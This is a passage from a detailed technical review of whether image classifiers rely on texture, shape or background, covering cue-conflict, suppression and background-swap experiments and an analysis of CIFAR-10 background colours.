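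Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested the second explanation by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflict. They trained one copy of each network to name the shape and another to name the texture. They used three sets of images: those of Geirhos and colleagues, ImageNet photographs with added noise or fog as the "texture", and pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. The letters allow the fairest comparison because the same 26 letters serve as shape and as texture. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with fewer examples and less training, so a built-in preference for texture is an unlikely explanation.

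Hermann and colleagues looked for the cause in how people train networks on ImageNet, starting with random cropping. The standard recipe takes a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and rescales it to 224 by 224 pixels. Suppose a cat is 140 pixels long in a 224 by 224 photograph. To contain the whole cat, a square crop must cover at least

$$\left(\frac{140}{224}\right)^2 \approx 39\%$$

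of the picture. If crop areas are spread evenly between 8% and 100%, about a third of square crops are too small to fit the cat wherever they fall, and many larger ones cut off its head or tail. But almost any crop that includes part of the cat includes some fur. Fur is then a dependable sign of a cat in training, while the complete outline is often missing.

To check this, they trained networks on fixed central crops. Shape bias rose in all four networks, from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet. These gains support the cropping explanation, but most of the texture preference remained. Accuracy also fell, from 76.6% to 70.7% in ResNet-50. Cropping should push networks towards texture much less on CIFAR-10, where standard training shifts a photograph by only a few pixels.

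Other changes to the training images had effects of similar size. Hermann and colleagues applied each one to half of the training images of a ResNet-50 that still used random crops. Blurring raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 25.2%, colour distortion to 25.8% and random noise to 30.7%. Rotating images by quarter turns had no effect. Colour distortion, blur and noise together gave 36.1%, and setting the minimum crop at 64% of the photograph raised this to 48.7%. With stronger distortions and three times as much training, but no stylized images, shape bias reached 62.2%, which means the network answered by shape more often than by texture. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs dropped to 71.1%.

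The labels are another possible cause. ImageNet's many dog breeds have similar outlines, so a network may need to use their coats to tell them apart. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training networks on tasks that need no class labels and then fitting a classifier on top. A ResNet-50 trained to tell how far an image had been rotated reached a shape bias of 32.3%, against 21.9% for one trained on labels, but another label-free task lowered it to 14.4%. The best label-free method, SimCLR, which trains on distorted images, reached 37.0%. An ordinary network trained with labels on the same distorted images reached 40.4%, so the distortions probably mattered more than the absence of labels. The classifiers on top still learned from ImageNet's fine-grained labels, so the experiment does not rule out an effect of the dog breeds. CIFAR-10 has only one dog class, so any such effect would be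 smaller there.

Architecture made only a modest difference. Hermann and colleagues measured a shape bias of 23.2% in a ResNet-50 and 20.2% in a version that replaced convolution with attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system ranged from 14.9% to 36.7%. Among 16 accurate ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias, but all 16 chose texture most of the time.

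A network can detect shape and still have a low shape bias. Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained simple classifiers to predict the shape or texture category of a cue-conflict image from the networks' internal filter responses. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. Using the last layer of ResNet-50 before averaging, they identified shape with 66.2% accuracy and texture with 80.9%. Shape accuracy fell in later layers of both networks. Much of the preference for texture therefore arises late, when the network turns its filter responses into a classification.

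### Shape bias in newer models

The scores of 17% to 43% come from networks more than ten years old, and they are a poor guide to vision-language models, which pair an image network with a language model. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave such models the cue-conflict images and asked which of the 16 categories best described each one. Of the 19 models that followed the instructions, 18 chose shape more often than texture. The table lists some of these models and the share of images for which each named either the shape or the texture category.

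| Vision-language model | Shape bias | Named either cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (Preview) | 47.9% | 69.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 82.3% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 89.3% |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 72.3% |

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and their developers have since replaced the commercial ones several times, so the scores do not describe current products. They still show that some neural networks classify images without a strong preference for texture.

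Part of the difference comes from the image network. Many of the models use a version of CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions and has a shape bias of about 60% on its own. The wording of the question also matters. Gavrikov and colleagues moved the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 between 49% and 72% by changing only the wording, with little effect on how often the model named one of the two cues. People resist such instructions to a similar degree. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape and name the texture, human shape bias fell from 96% to only about 70%.

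Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm the older finding that conventional networks prefer texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that 70% to 80% of ResNet-50's choices follow texture. It also reports that shape scores rise when the background texture is masked out. Style transfer applies the conflicting texture to the originally white background as well as the object, so some of the apparent preference for an object's texture is a response to pixels outside the object. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also finds a texture preference in conventional convolutional networks, while models that learn to generate images lean more towards shape.

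The size of the texture preference depends heavily on the test images, which is one of the main objections from those who think networks rely on shape. Kim and colleagues built a new benchmark with separate shape and texture images, chosen so that people could recognise both easily. They score a network by how highly it ranks the correct class. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the original cue-conflict images and 0.49 on the new benchmark. They also used the new benchmark to test three sizes each of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. All six models had a statistically significant preference for shape.

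*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports the recent result closest to CIFAR-10 in image size, using a cue-conflict version of TinyImageNet, a dataset of 64 by 64 pixel photographs. Standard image networks also mostly followed texture on these images, while networks trained with language guidance shifted clearly towards shape. A preference for texture can therefore persist at much lower resolution, although these images still have four times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10.

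## The case that networks classify by shape

The older view is the shape hypothesis, in which successive layers combine edges into parts and then into whole shapes. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested a version of it using a method from research on how children learn words. A child who learns the name of a new object tends to apply it to other objects of the same shape, even if their colour differs.

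Ritter and colleagues gave Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, sets of three pictures, such as a silver tuning fork, a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. They checked whether the network's last-layer responses to the silver fork were closer to its responses to the black fork, which matched it in shape, or to the capo, which matched it in color. The shape match was closer in 68% of 50 sets taken from psychology experiments and in 97% of 30 sets that they collected from the web, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

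These results show that shape influenced this network's classifications more than colour did. Ritter and colleagues did not test shape against texture, so a network with a strong texture preference could have passed their test. Researchers who have recently argued for shape have had to address the cue-conflict results directly.

### Objections to the cue-conflict images

Burgert and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict images push networks towards texture. One reason is that style transfer copies colour and pieces of contour as well as texture, so an image with the shape of a boat and the "texture" of chairs still contains recognisable bits of chair. A network that answers "chair" may have responded to those bits.

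Kim and colleagues found evidence of this mixing by comparing how well ImageNet networks recognised each class in the cue-conflict images, in solid silhouettes and in edge drawings. Accuracy on the shape cue correlated with accuracy on edge drawings, but hardly with accuracy on silhouettes. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with accuracy on the pure shape pictures, which should not happen if the cue contains only texture.

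Burgert and colleagues also object that the texture covers the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it. This matters because the networks average over positions. A ResNet-50 has 49 positions in its final feature maps. If a cat covers 30% of a picture textured with elephant skin, about 15 of these positions lie over the cat, but all 49 lie over elephant skin.

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, measured how much the background affects shape bias. When they painted everything outside the object white in the original cue-conflict images, the shape bias of an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3%, with no change to the network. A white background also makes the silhouette stand out more, but shape bias was still 55.2% when they put a landscape behind the object instead.

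Geirhos and colleagues had found that a texture bias remained when they cut silhouettes out of texture images. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to contours inside the object, such as the line of a cat's jaw, which style transfer keeps and a filled silhouette lacks. They also shrank the masked objects. Halving an object's width and height halves its outline but quarters its area, so texture should lose more than shape. Shape bias rose to 87.7%, although the share of images in which the network named either cue fell from 66.3% to 57.1%.

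The background objection is therefore serious, since removing the extra texture turns a clear texture preference into a shape preference. But the ResNet-50 still didn't classify like a person, since a third of its decisions on the masked images followed texture, compared with about 4% of human decisions on the original images.

The remaining objection is that participants clicked on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape when they were unsure. This could have inflated the human score of 95.9%, but it does not affect the networks' scores.

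### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues used a suppression test instead. They chose 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 categories, such as airplane, cat and knife. A ResNet-50 had classified most of them with high confidence, so the results apply to easy examples.

They suppressed global shape by cutting each 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares, each about 75 pixels wide. They suppressed local shape in the same way, using a 6 by 6 grid with squares about 37 pixels wide. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours and gives the most weight to those of similar colour. This smooths a cat's fur while keeping most of the edge between the cat and the sofa. They suppressed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale.

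Twenty people completed the same task. Each saw only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second, and then clicked on a written category name or on "not clear". The table shows the accuracy of people and some of the networks as a percentage of their accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
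| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when small squares of the image were shuffled. A ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe kept 62% after shuffling. The two have the same architecture, so the difference must come from training. The newer recipe uses longer training and distorts the training images more. Modern training alone does not guarantee the improvement, because EfficientNet also had an elaborate training recipe and did no better than the standard ResNet-50.

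Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%. This could exaggerate the losses, because a network that is merely less sure fails the test. When they accepted whichever category scored highest, the standard ResNet-50's figures were 88% for global shape, 36% for local shape and 84% for texture. The losses for local shape and texture stayed in the same order, with a large gap between them.

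They repeated the comparison on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In 88% of the classes, the network lost more accuracy from the fine shuffle than from the bilateral filter. The shuffle had unusually little effect on classes such as zebra, corn and stone wall, as one would expect of things with a repeated pattern. On average across the classes, the network kept 62% of its accuracy after texture suppression, well below the 80% it kept with 16 categories. This fits the idea that networks need more texture to tell apart narrow classes, such as dog breeds, than broad ones, such as CIFAR-10's.

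Local shape was also the most important cue in four other sets of everyday photographs, including STL10, whose ten classes are nearly the same as CIFAR-10's. But suppressing texture caused large losses on satellite and aerial photographs, so the weak effect on everyday photographs doesn't simply mean that the filter does nothing.

Because a network can use one cue when another is missing, Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two cues at a time, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy was highest when they left only shape, lower when they left only texture, and close to chance when they left only colour. But the "shape only" pictures still contained whatever texture the filter had not removed.

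### Local shape and the whole outline

These results count against the claim that networks depend mainly on fine surface texture. Shuffling squares 37 pixels wide leaves nearly all the fur in a cat photograph intact, so a network that needed only fur should still have recognized the cat.

The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy under the 3 by 3 shuffle, which breaks up the silhouette of any object that spans several squares. The results therefore do not show that networks depend on the global outline. Suppose a cat is 140 pixels long and its head is 45 pixels wide. The head can fit inside one of the 75-pixel squares of the 3 by 3 shuffle, but the 37-pixel squares of the finer shuffle always cut it. A network that recognised cats by their heads would lose little accuracy from the coarse shuffle and a great deal from the fine one. Burgert and colleagues observed this pattern and therefore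 describe the networks as relying on local shape.

A preference for shape in the cue-conflict test does not show that a network relies on the outline. *The Shape of Events* (2026) applied patch shuffling to a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, and its accuracy fell much as an ordinary network's did. If the stylized training had taught the network to use large-scale shape, coarse shuffling should have hurt its accuracy more than the ordinary network's.

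### Unequal suppression and false edges

Measurements by Burgert and colleagues suggest that the two manipulations differ substantially in severity, which weakens the comparison between 80% and 28%. The researchers checked each manipulation with two measures of fine detail and two measures of how well edges match the original. At nearly the same setting as in the main experiment, the bilateral filter left 52% of the fine detail, so by this measure the network could still use about half of the texture. The 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the edge match. The researchers acknowledge that their methods reduce cues without eliminating them.

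Shuffling also creates edges that were not in the photograph. Where a square of sofa lands next to a square of cat, a straight line appears between them, and a network may react to these lines as well as to the missing shapes. To estimate this effect, Burgert and colleagues copied thin strips from along the borders of the shuffled squares and laid them over the unshuffled photograph.

| Network | Grid | Lines only | Full shuffle |
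|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 4 × 4 | 80.9% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8 × 8 | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4 × 4 | 95.7% | 85.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 × 8 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

The full shuffle does more damage in every case, so false edges do not fully explain the loss. But for the standard ResNet-50, the lines alone produce roughly half of the loss on the finest grid. The lines are an imperfect control because they also interrupt some real contours. Still, the figure of 28% probably overstates how much this network depends on local shape. This criticism applies much less to ConvNeXtV2, which the lines barely affect.

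Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both manipulations on one scale. They described each image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements of its colours and fine patterns, without using the networks under test. In these measurements, images of the same category form loose clusters. The separability $J$ of the categories is the spread between clusters divided by the spread within them, and the damage done by a manipulation is

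$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. A value of 0 means that the categories are as easy to tell apart as before, and 0.5 means that half of the separability is gone.

Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture by blurring and shape by grid distortion, which bends the picture like a rubber sheet to avoid creating false edges. At equal SDI, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy after blurring than after distortion. They conclude that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

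The matched scale is an improvement, but other things changed too. Grid distortion bends a cat's ear without detaching it from the head, so it may leave local shape easier to recognise than shuffling does. At one typical setting, blurring left only 57% to 79% of the edge match, depending on the measure. The networks' greater losses under blurring could therefore reflect missing contours as well as missing texture.

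The index may also be biased against shape. It compares measurements from fixed regions of the picture, so moving an ear into the next region could count as damage even if the ear is still easy to recognise. Distortion would then do less real harm than blurring at the same SDI. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the manipulations, networks, dataset and measurements they used. Which cue matters more in full-size photographs is still disputed.

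### Separate pictures for each cue

Kim and colleagues used separate pictures for shape and texture in their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clock and hourglass, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral, and collected 300 photographs for each class. A standard ResNet-50 shows almost no preference between shape and texture on this benchmark.

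To make a shape picture, they separated the object from its background, blurred its interior to remove the texture, and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, they cut patches of four sizes from inside the object, avoiding its edges, and rearranged them. People checked the pictures and removed the ones that had failed.

Human participants found these cues much clearer than the original ones. They correctly named 99% of the new shape pictures and 87% of the new texture pictures. Other participants, asked to name both cues in the original cue-conflict images, correctly named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. Kim and colleagues also measured agreement between participants using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture in the new benchmark, compared with 0.73 and 0.29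 for the original images. The original textures are a poor basis for comparing people with networks because people can't reliably name them.

The benchmark also gives separate scores for the two cues. Each network ranks all the ImageNet classes for each picture, and its score is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the correct class for picture $i$. First place earns 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The table compares these scores with the shape bias that Kim and colleagues measured on the original images. They used their own choice of trained networks, so some values differ from those of Geirhos and colleagues.

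| Network | Shape score | Texture score | Shape bias on original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6% |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 | 26% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 11% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| ResNet-50, blended training images | 0.85 | 0.68 | 20% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

AlexNet has a higher shape bias than VGG-16 or the standard ResNet-50 on the original images, but it is the worst of the three at recognising the new shape pictures. The last two rows differ even more. Adversarial training uses images with tiny pixel changes chosen to mislead the network. The adversarially trained network in the table had the strongest training of this type. It looks highly shape-biased on the original images, yet it recognises both cues less well than the standard ResNet-50. Training on blended and partly masked photographs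 greatly improved recognition of shape and also improved recognition of texture, but it slightly reduced shape bias on the original images.

REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network can recognise each cue on its own. It does not measure which cue the network uses in a photograph that contains both. The two scores also come from different classes, so a network that recognises hourglass contours and strawberry skin equally well may still identify cats by their fur. Kim and colleagues found that the benchmark gave less reliable results when they included classes without a single distinctive cue. Several CIFAR-10 animals seem to be such classes, because they have both a recognisable outline and a recognisable coat.

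Kim and colleagues also criticise Burgert and colleagues' suppression test. They argue that networks trained to favour shape should show a stronger preference for it, and report that their own benchmark detects this shift while the suppression test does not. This argument holds only if the training worked as intended. The Stylized-ImageNet result in *The Shape of Events* gives some reason to doubt that it did, because a network can learn to ignore misleading textures without becoming more sensitive to large-scale shape.

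### Cues of equal strength

Natural photographs never contain shape and texture in exactly equal amounts, so Wolff and Wolff built images in which they could control both. They used three shapes (square, triangle and plus sign), three textures (banded, blocky and wavy) and four colours, shown as plain circles. The images in each class showed two of these ten features on a black background. One class might have a plus sign and a wavy patch, and another a blue circle and a triangle.

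They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to tell five such classes apart. They then tested it on new combinations, such as the plus sign from one class with the blue circle from another. If the network named the first class, it had relied more on the plus sign than on the blue circle. Nine sets of five classes covered all 45 possible pairs of features.

The network most often classified by the feature with the most pixels, whether that was a shape, a texture or a colour. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. The network also relied less on features that were less dependable. It relied less on the blue circle if the circle's hue varied between images, if it looked more like the green circle, or if it was missing from some of the training images of its class. With size and dependability controlled, the network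 showed no strong preference for any kind of cue.

This result agrees with the experiment on large and small letters, which also gave no sign of a built-in preference for texture. But a banded patch is far simpler than fur, and this experiment does not establish how strong each cue is in real photographs. It matters to the larger dispute mainly because it shows that a test can produce a preference for either cue by giving that cue more pixels. The texture-filled backgrounds of the cue-conflict images appear to have produced a preference for texture in this way.

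### The border between local shape and texture

Some of the disagreement is over definitions. If a network identified a photograph packed with bottles from the neck of one bottle, it would be using texture by Geirhos and colleagues' definition but local shape by Burgert and colleagues' definition. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the original cue-conflict experiment may have detected reliance on local shape.

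Large patterns also make it harder to separate texture from shape. If the spots on an animal's coat are 40 pixels wide, a 6 by 6 shuffle cuts through every one of them, and the test counts this as a loss of local shape. A bilateral filter would leave spots that large mostly intact, so a test using the filter could miss the network's reliance on them as texture.

In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) still call texture bias well known and describe it as a tendency to favor local patterns over global shapes. That description would also cover the reliance on local shape that Burgert and colleagues report.

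## How much the background gives away in full-size photographs and in CIFAR-10

A network can recognise a cat by its outline or fur, but the background is a separate source of evidence. Researchers have measured fairly thoroughly how much the background reveals in full-size photographs, but they have only partly measured this in CIFAR-10.

### Photographs without their objects

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built ImageNet-9, a dataset for separating objects from backgrounds. They grouped many of ImageNet's narrow classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, musical instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, so random guessing is right 11.1% of the time. Every photograph has exactly one annotated object box. For the tests on backgrounds alone, they left out photographs in which the box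 filled more than 90% of the image.

They made seven altered versions of the photographs. Two versions remove everything inside the box around the object and fill it with either plain black or copies of a strip of the surrounding background. A third removes only the object, using an algorithm called GrabCut that estimates which pixels belong to it, and leaves a black silhouette. The remaining four keep the object and replace what is behind it with black or with a background from the same class, a random class, or the next class on the list. For example, an insect on a leaf might be moved to a leaf from another insect photograph or to water from a fish photograph.

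Xiao and colleagues chose not to fill the holes with an inpainting network. Such a network may have learned that a gap in the middle of a flower usually contains an insect, and would then paint one in, revealing the class. Fatima and colleagues took this risk by using inpainting for their object-free pictures.

Xiao and colleagues then trained new classifiers on the images without objects and reported accuracy of around 40 to 50%. A ResNet-50 trained on the strip-filled images correctly classified 50.25% of other strip-filled images and 49.06% of ordinary photographs. The same architecture trained on an equal number of ordinary photographs reached 85.95%. Training on backgrounds alone therefore gave more than half the accuracy of training on whole photographs.

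Some of that accuracy comes from the object, because a black box still shows how large the object was and whether it was tall or wide. To estimate this leak, Xiao and colleagues took a network trained only on objects against black backgrounds and tested it on the background-only images. It classified about 23% correctly, twice the chance rate, presumably by using the boxes. The silhouette version leaks far more because it preserves the object's outline. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on that version reached 70.91%, but this figure does not measure how much the background gives away.

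### Objects on the wrong background

These results show how much information the background contains. To measure what networks use when the object is also present, Xiao and colleagues compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. Both kinds of image contain pasted edges, so the difference in accuracy, which they call the background gap, mostly reflects the change of background. The table gives results for three networks trained on all of ImageNet and for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet's photographs of the nine broad classes.

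| Network | Training classes | Ordinary photographs | Background only | Same-class background | Random background | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | 1,000 | 91.0% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 1,000 | 95.6% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 96.2% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 9 | 96.3% | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

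All four networks do worse when the background doesn't match the object. The two ResNet-50s have almost the same accuracy as each other on ordinary photographs, and also on random backgrounds, so the nine-class network has a larger gap because it does better when the background matches. It has learned to use the background more, as its 43.6% accuracy on backgrounds alone also suggests.

This difference bears on CIFAR-10, which also has a handful of broad classes. Narrow classes such as dog breeds share scenes, so a network trained on them would be expected to rely more on the object. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks on the same photographs with either 9 or 144 class labels, the finer labels reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3. More training data made no noticeable difference, and they leave the small gap of the ImageNet networks unexplained. The experiment suggests that broad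 classes, if anything, make a network use the background slightly more.

Xiao and colleagues also claim that networks require the background for about 35% of the images. They count an image if the network classified the original correctly but failed once the object was on a random background. The 35% figure is probably too high. For the ResNet-50 trained on the smaller set of ordinary photographs, moving an object to another background of its own class lowered accuracy from 85.95% to 73.80%. Rough cut-out edges and the loss of the original scene can both cause that drop. A random background lowered accuracy further, to 53.58%. So networks failed on some of the 35% because of the cutting and pasting, or because the new background pointed to a wrong class, and not because the object alone didn't provide enough information.

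Their most quoted figure is that 87.5% of objects are vulnerable to an adversarial background, meaning that at least one background from another class makes the network name that class. This is a worst case, because the experimenters could try many backgrounds on each object and one success was enough. The most effective insect background made the network label 52% of the non-insect objects "insect", but most insect backgrounds were much less effective. When the background came from the next class on the list, which is always wrong but not chosen to fool the network, the nine-class ResNet-50 in the table still classified 71.21% of the objects correctly.

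A network's dependence on the background also changes with training, even though the photographs stay as informative as before. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on objects with random backgrounds, so that the scene no longer predicted the label. Its accuracy on random backgrounds was 71.53%, compared with 53.58% for an ordinarily trained network. Accuracy on backgrounds alone fell to around 15%, not far above chance. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 85.95% to 73.23%. Part of that loss could come from training on pasted pictures, and part comes from ignoring a cue that is usually right.

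### Stronger and newer networks

Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying backgrounds alone, and also lost less accuracy when the background was wrong. A stronger network gets more information from the background when the object is missing, but it also recognises the object more reliably, so it needs the background less when the object is present.

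Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, independently found the same pattern in 32 networks. They painted the object white in 31,801 ImageNet photographs where it covered between 5% and 70% of the image. A ResNet-18 still classified 0.89% of the images correctly, and the strongest network, which had been trained on about a billion images before ImageNet, classified 5.88% correctly. The chance rate with 1,000 classes is 0.1%. When they replaced the background with white or with a texture, the stronger networks lost less accuracy than the weaker ones.

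These percentages are far below the 40 to 50% from ImageNet-9, though both describe backgrounds from ImageNet photographs. Sehwag and colleagues tested networks that sorted images into 1,000 classes and had never trained on images with a white hole, while Xiao and colleagues used nine classes and trained on the altered images. Accuracy from background alone is hard to interpret without knowing the number of classes and how the network was trained. Sehwag and colleagues also warn that some boxes miss part of the object or some of the objects, such as a few ants in a group, so some "backgrounds" still contain what the network is supposed to classify.

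Two studies from 2026 show that newer methods have not removed the problem. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of water or land, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 4,555 of the 4,795 birds are on the expected background, and only 56 waterbirds are on land. A pretrained ResNet-50 trained on this set reached 93.6% accuracy overall, but 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the birds on unexpected backgrounds from training, accuracy on the test images fell to 68.4% overall and 33.4% on the worst combination.

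They also tested three large general-purpose models without training them on the task. On the worst combination, CLIP got 31.5% right and SAM 3, a model built mainly for outlining objects, got 38.0%. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, got 70.6%, compared with 86.5% overall, even though its prompt included an instruction to ignore the background. Broad pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore the background. These scores are harder to interpret than the ResNet-50's, because some errors may occur when a model hasn't learned which species count as waterbirds.

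As a remedy, Roder and Schweighofer propose automatically cutting out the training birds and pasting them onto one another's backgrounds. This gave 95.1% accuracy overall and about 92% on the worst combination of bird and background, even though the original training set had no birds on unexpected backgrounds. The ResNet-50 could evidently tell the birds apart all along. However, all of these results come from pasted composites with two classes, so they show how a network handles a very strong link between scene and label, but not how strong such links are in natural photographs.

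Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, used ImageNet-9 to test networks that had learned without labels from head-mounted video. One network was trained on whole frames of 540 by 540 pixels, and others only on a square around the point where a model predicted the wearer was looking. Networks trained on squares of 224 or 336 pixels relied less on the background and more on the object than the whole-frame network did. With squares of 112 pixels the trend reversed, presumably because squares that small often cut through the object. The results for the larger squares give some support to the idea that CIFAR-10's tight framing, if it really is tight, should also make networks rely less on the background.

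### The colours behind CIFAR-10's objects

The work on CIFAR-10 described here includes no comparable set of altered photographs, but it does include labels for the simplest property of the backgrounds, their main colour. Chiu, Chen and Ma (2022), in *Better May Not Be Fairer*, labelled this colour in all 10,000 test images and named the result CIFAR10-B.

One person with experience in computer vision labelled the images by the colour that covered most of the area around the object. If two colours covered about the same area, the labeller chose the one that appeared farther away. There were seven colours to choose from, plus an "others" category for images with several equally prominent colours, a colour not on the list, or an object so large that the background colour was impossible to judge. Two other people checked the labels of 500 random images. They agreed with 91.8% at first and another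 5.4% after discussion.

The table gives the number of images for each class and colour, with column totals added.

| Class | Green | Blue | Brown | Grey | White | Black | Red | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 85 | 609 | 102 | 112 | 81 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Automobile | 177 | 147 | 230 | 262 | 130 | 34 | 15 | 5 |
| Ship | 71 | 711 | 56 | 88 | 45 | 15 | 0 | 14 |
| Truck | 121 | 278 | 177 | 180 | 187 | 24 | 2 | 31 |
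| Bird | 453 | 179 | 237 | 58 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 9 |
| Cat | 171 | 137 | 299 | 130 | 57 | 84 | 63 | 59 |
| Deer | 604 | 99 | 227 | 27 | 8 | 25 | 4 | 6 |
| Dog | 271 | 124 | 297 | 90 | 39 | 81 | 58 | 40 |
| Frog | 417 | 75 | 238 | 64 | 56 | 49 | 15 | 86 |
| Horse | 493 | 108 | 251 | 29 | 41 | 50 | 7 | 21 |
| Total | 2,863 | 2,467 | 2,114 | 1,040 | 676 | 401 | 168 | 271 |

The "others" column, which bears on the claim that CIFAR-10's objects leave little background, holds only 271 images, some of them because their backgrounds have mixed or unusual colours. In at least 97% of the test images, then, a person could see enough background to name its colour. Frogs and cats, which people often photograph in close-up, account for more than half of these 271 images.

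The remaining figures are calculated from the counts, and Chiu and colleagues do not report them. Of the 2,467 images with a blue background, 711 show ships and 609 show airplanes, so two of the ten classes make up 54% of these images. Deer, horses, birds and frogs make up 69% of the images with a green background. A brown background is almost no help in identifying the class, because even the most common class, cat, accounts for only 14% of those images.

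Now suppose a classifier knows only the colour category and always guesses the commonest class for it. It says "deer" for green, "automobile" for grey, "ship" for blue, "truck" for white, "frog" for "others", and "cat" for black, brown and red. The number of correct answers is

$$604 + 262 + 711 + 187 + 86 + 84 + 299 + 63 = 2{,}296$$

or 23% of the 10,000 images, against 10% for blind guessing. The score is very slightly flattering, because the guesses come from the same images that they are tested on.

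Colour is more useful for narrowing down the class than for identifying it exactly. With two guesses per image, the same classifier would include the right class 42% of the time, against 20% by chance. It would tell animals from vehicles correctly 75% of the time, against 60% for always answering "animal", since six of the ten classes are animals.

In bits, the information that the colour category $C$ carries about the label $Y$ is

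$$I(Y;C) = \log_2 10 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{10{,}000}\, H(Y \mid c) \approx 3.32 - 3.00 = 0.32$$

where $n_c$ is the number of images with colour $c$ and $H(Y \mid c)$ is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the colour is known. Colour thus supplies about a tenth of the label's 3.32 bits. That is far less than the 2.3 bits in the invented dataset where each of five scenes belonged to exactly two classes. The real classes do share colours, and they share them untidily. Ships are mostly on blue, but trucks turn up on almost everything.

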